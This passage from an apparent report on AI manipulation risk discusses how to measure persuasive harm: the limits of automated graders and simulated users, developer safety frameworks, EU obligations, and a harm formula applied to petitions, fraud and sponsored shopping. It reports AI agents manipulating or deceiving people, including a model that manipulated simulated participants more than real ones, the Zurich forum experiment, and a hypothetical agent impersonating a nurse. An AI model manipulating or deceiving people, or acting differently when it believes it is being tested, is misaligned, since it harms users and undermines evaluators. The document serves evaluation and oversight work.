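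A detector can correctly label a message manipulative even if the message influences no one. Automated graders are therefore better suited to measuring manipulative methods than their effects on people.

Simulated users also react differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared them using an online forum where posters confirm which replies changed their view. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A test with simulated targets could therefore underestimate an agent that persuades through affection or fear, as romance scammers do. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini also behaved differently, using manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

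Trials with people are slow, and researchers cannot ethically try to recruit volunteers into a terrorist group. Developers can run automated tests on every version of a model to find changes in its behaviour, then use trials to measure how much those changes affect people. They should not conclude from an automated score alone that a model is too weak a persuader to be dangerous.

### What developers and the EU track

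Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, developers say which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. The companies disagree on whether to include manipulation among those abilities.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had tracked it alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The revised framework concentrates on severe harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and a gradual change in public opinion fits that description poorly.

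Google DeepMind added it five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new tests, including some with human participants. In the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figures for how many people a model would have to influence or by how much.

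The two companies seem to agree that this harm usually develops slowly. Google DeepMind cites this and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require the most costly security for a manipulative model, but it still tests models for the ability to manipulate people. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of addressing how people actually use its products. It works less well for a model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI being able to monitor it, so testing before release is the developer's last chance to act.

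When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may take into account that rival models are already as capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. The weakness of this approach is that if every developer reasons this way, each release can look acceptable while the total danger grows.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. This one assesses manipulation as a capability, along with weapons and hacking, and deals with malicious use separately. Readers who compare system cards need to check for this distinction, since one company's manipulation score may measure ability and another's refusals.

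Under the EU's code of practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The conflicting test results suggest that a company could learn little from a single assessment. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which tasks the company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. They also want companies to report refusals separately and use several tests that match the risk.

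### A sum for comparing the settings

None of these scores can be added to a fraud loss or compared with a change in votes. A rough common measure of harm in the result is:

harm = people contacted × share who engage × change in behaviour × harm per change

The change in behaviour is the difference between what people who engage do and what they would have done otherwise. The table applies the calculation to a million people in each of three settings. The petition column uses the 19.7-point effect from the British experiment and assumes that 1% of people engage. The other two columns use invented figures, in line with the earlier examples of fraud and overpriced headphones.

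| | Petition | Fraud | Overpriced purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People contacted** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Share who engage** | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| **Change in behaviour** | 19.7 pp | 2.5 pp | 10 pp |
| **People whose behaviour changes** | 1,970 | 250 | 100,000 |
| **Harm per change** | No agreed value | $2,000 | $10 |
| **Total** | 1,970 extra signatures | $500,000 | $1 million |

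The shopping agent causes a larger dollar loss than the fraudster, largely because everyone who asks it for advice is already engaging with it. Each extra signature on the petition would have to do about $254 of harm to match the fraud and about $508 to match the shoppers' overpayments. Many of the signers already agreed with the petition and may have been glad of the reminder, in which case the harm could be zero.

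If the agent had pretended to be a local nurse, it would have deceived all 10,000 people who talked to it, including the 8,030 or more whose behaviour it did not change. Harm in the result grows with the number of people who act differently, but harm in the method grows with everyone who talks to the agent, so an agent that persuades hardly anyone can still do a lot of harm through its method.

Published figures are hard to compare partly because most cover only one part of this calculation. The Breakout Scale describes how far a message spreads. Experiments measure the change in behaviour among people who have agreed to take part. Fraud complaints record losses but not how many people the criminals approached. Errors in the parts also multiply. If the share of people who engage, the change in behaviour and the harm per change could each be three times too high or too low, the total could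 be 27 times too high or too low.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up dollars ignores how much each loss hurts. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. For someone with wealth W who loses L, the hurt is then:

hurt = ln(W / (W − L))

If everyone has $50,000, the 250 fraud victims suffer about 10 units of harm in total and the 100,000 shoppers about 20, the same ratio as their dollar losses. If everyone has only $2,500, the totals are almost equal, at 402 and 401. If they have less than that, the fraud does more harm even though it takes half as much money. Criminals who target people with few savings may therefore do more harm than the amount they steal suggests. The formula also leaves out shame, fear and the loss of a supposed friend.

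The political harm from each extra signature or vote also varies. An extra 1,970 signatures could be decisive for a petition just short of its target but make no difference to one with a million names. Extra votes likewise matter more in a close election, so an average harm per vote would mean little.

An agent may also harm people it never contacted, such as the members of r/ChangeMyView who only heard about the Zurich experiment afterwards. Researchers could add a separate term for how many people hear about a deception and how much trust each of them loses, but they have no good estimate of the loss of trust.

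Displacement, by contrast, means a raw count can overstate an agent's effect. If 150 of the 250 fraud victims would have lost the same money to a human scammer, the agent added only 100 victims and $200,000 in losses. The control group in the petition experiment rules out displacement only in the short term, since some participants might have signed the same petition a month later without prompting.

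Ranking the harms by what outsiders can observe may reverse the order, making the political campaign look largest and the commercial harm invisible. If 4.8% of fraud victims complain, as in the research the FTC cites, the authorities would hear from about 12 of the 250. They would probably hear from none of the 100,000 shoppers. All 1,970 extra signatures would appear on the petition, although nobody could tell them from the rest.

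### A measure for each setting

No single unit covers the harms in politics, commerce, crime and social life, so each setting needs a measure that fits its main harm. Each measure should count everyone the agent approached, including those who ignored it.

| | Suitable measure | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| **Political** | Difference in turnout, or in votes reported afterwards, between people randomly assigned to an agent's messages and people assigned to none | Who saw or answered the messages of real campaigns |
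| **Commercial** | Extra money spent per 1,000 shoppers, compared with the same assistant without a sponsor, and how suitable the products were | Companies' own experiments, instructions to models, purchases and returns |
| **Criminal** | Extra money lost per 1,000 people approached, each loss as a share of the victim's savings, and the number needing crisis support | Failed approaches, unreported losses and reliable evidence of AI use |
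| **Social** | Change over several months in wellbeing and time spent with other people, with heavy users reported separately, and serious incidents per million users | Usage records linked to later outcomes, and trust in communities before an incident |

Commercial figures should be the easiest to obtain, because online companies can randomly show customers different versions of a service and compare what they buy. An auditor could require a company to run its assistant with and without a sponsor's instructions, then publish the difference in the price and quality of what customers buy. Sales alone would not be enough to measure harm, since a customer may pay more for a product that suits them better.

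For fraud, governments could survey a random sample of the public instead of relying on complaints. The survey would ask about failed attempts as well as losses, and respondents could choose to share the messages they received so investigators could check them for signs of AI. Even a good survey would find few people with very large losses. If one adult in 2,000 lost $100,000 or more in a year, a survey of 20,000 people would find about ten of them, and each would strongly affect the estimated total. Banks' records of disputed payments could make the estimate of these large losses more reliable.

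For social harm, trials like the month-long companionship study are too small to detect rare, severe harms, so researchers would also have to use records from millions of users. They would still need a comparison group, because people already in distress may be more likely to seek out a companion. Researchers could compare similar users before and after a company changes the app's behaviour, especially if the company introduces the change to randomly chosen users first. Companies already have the usage records, but they would need users' consent to link them to medical records.
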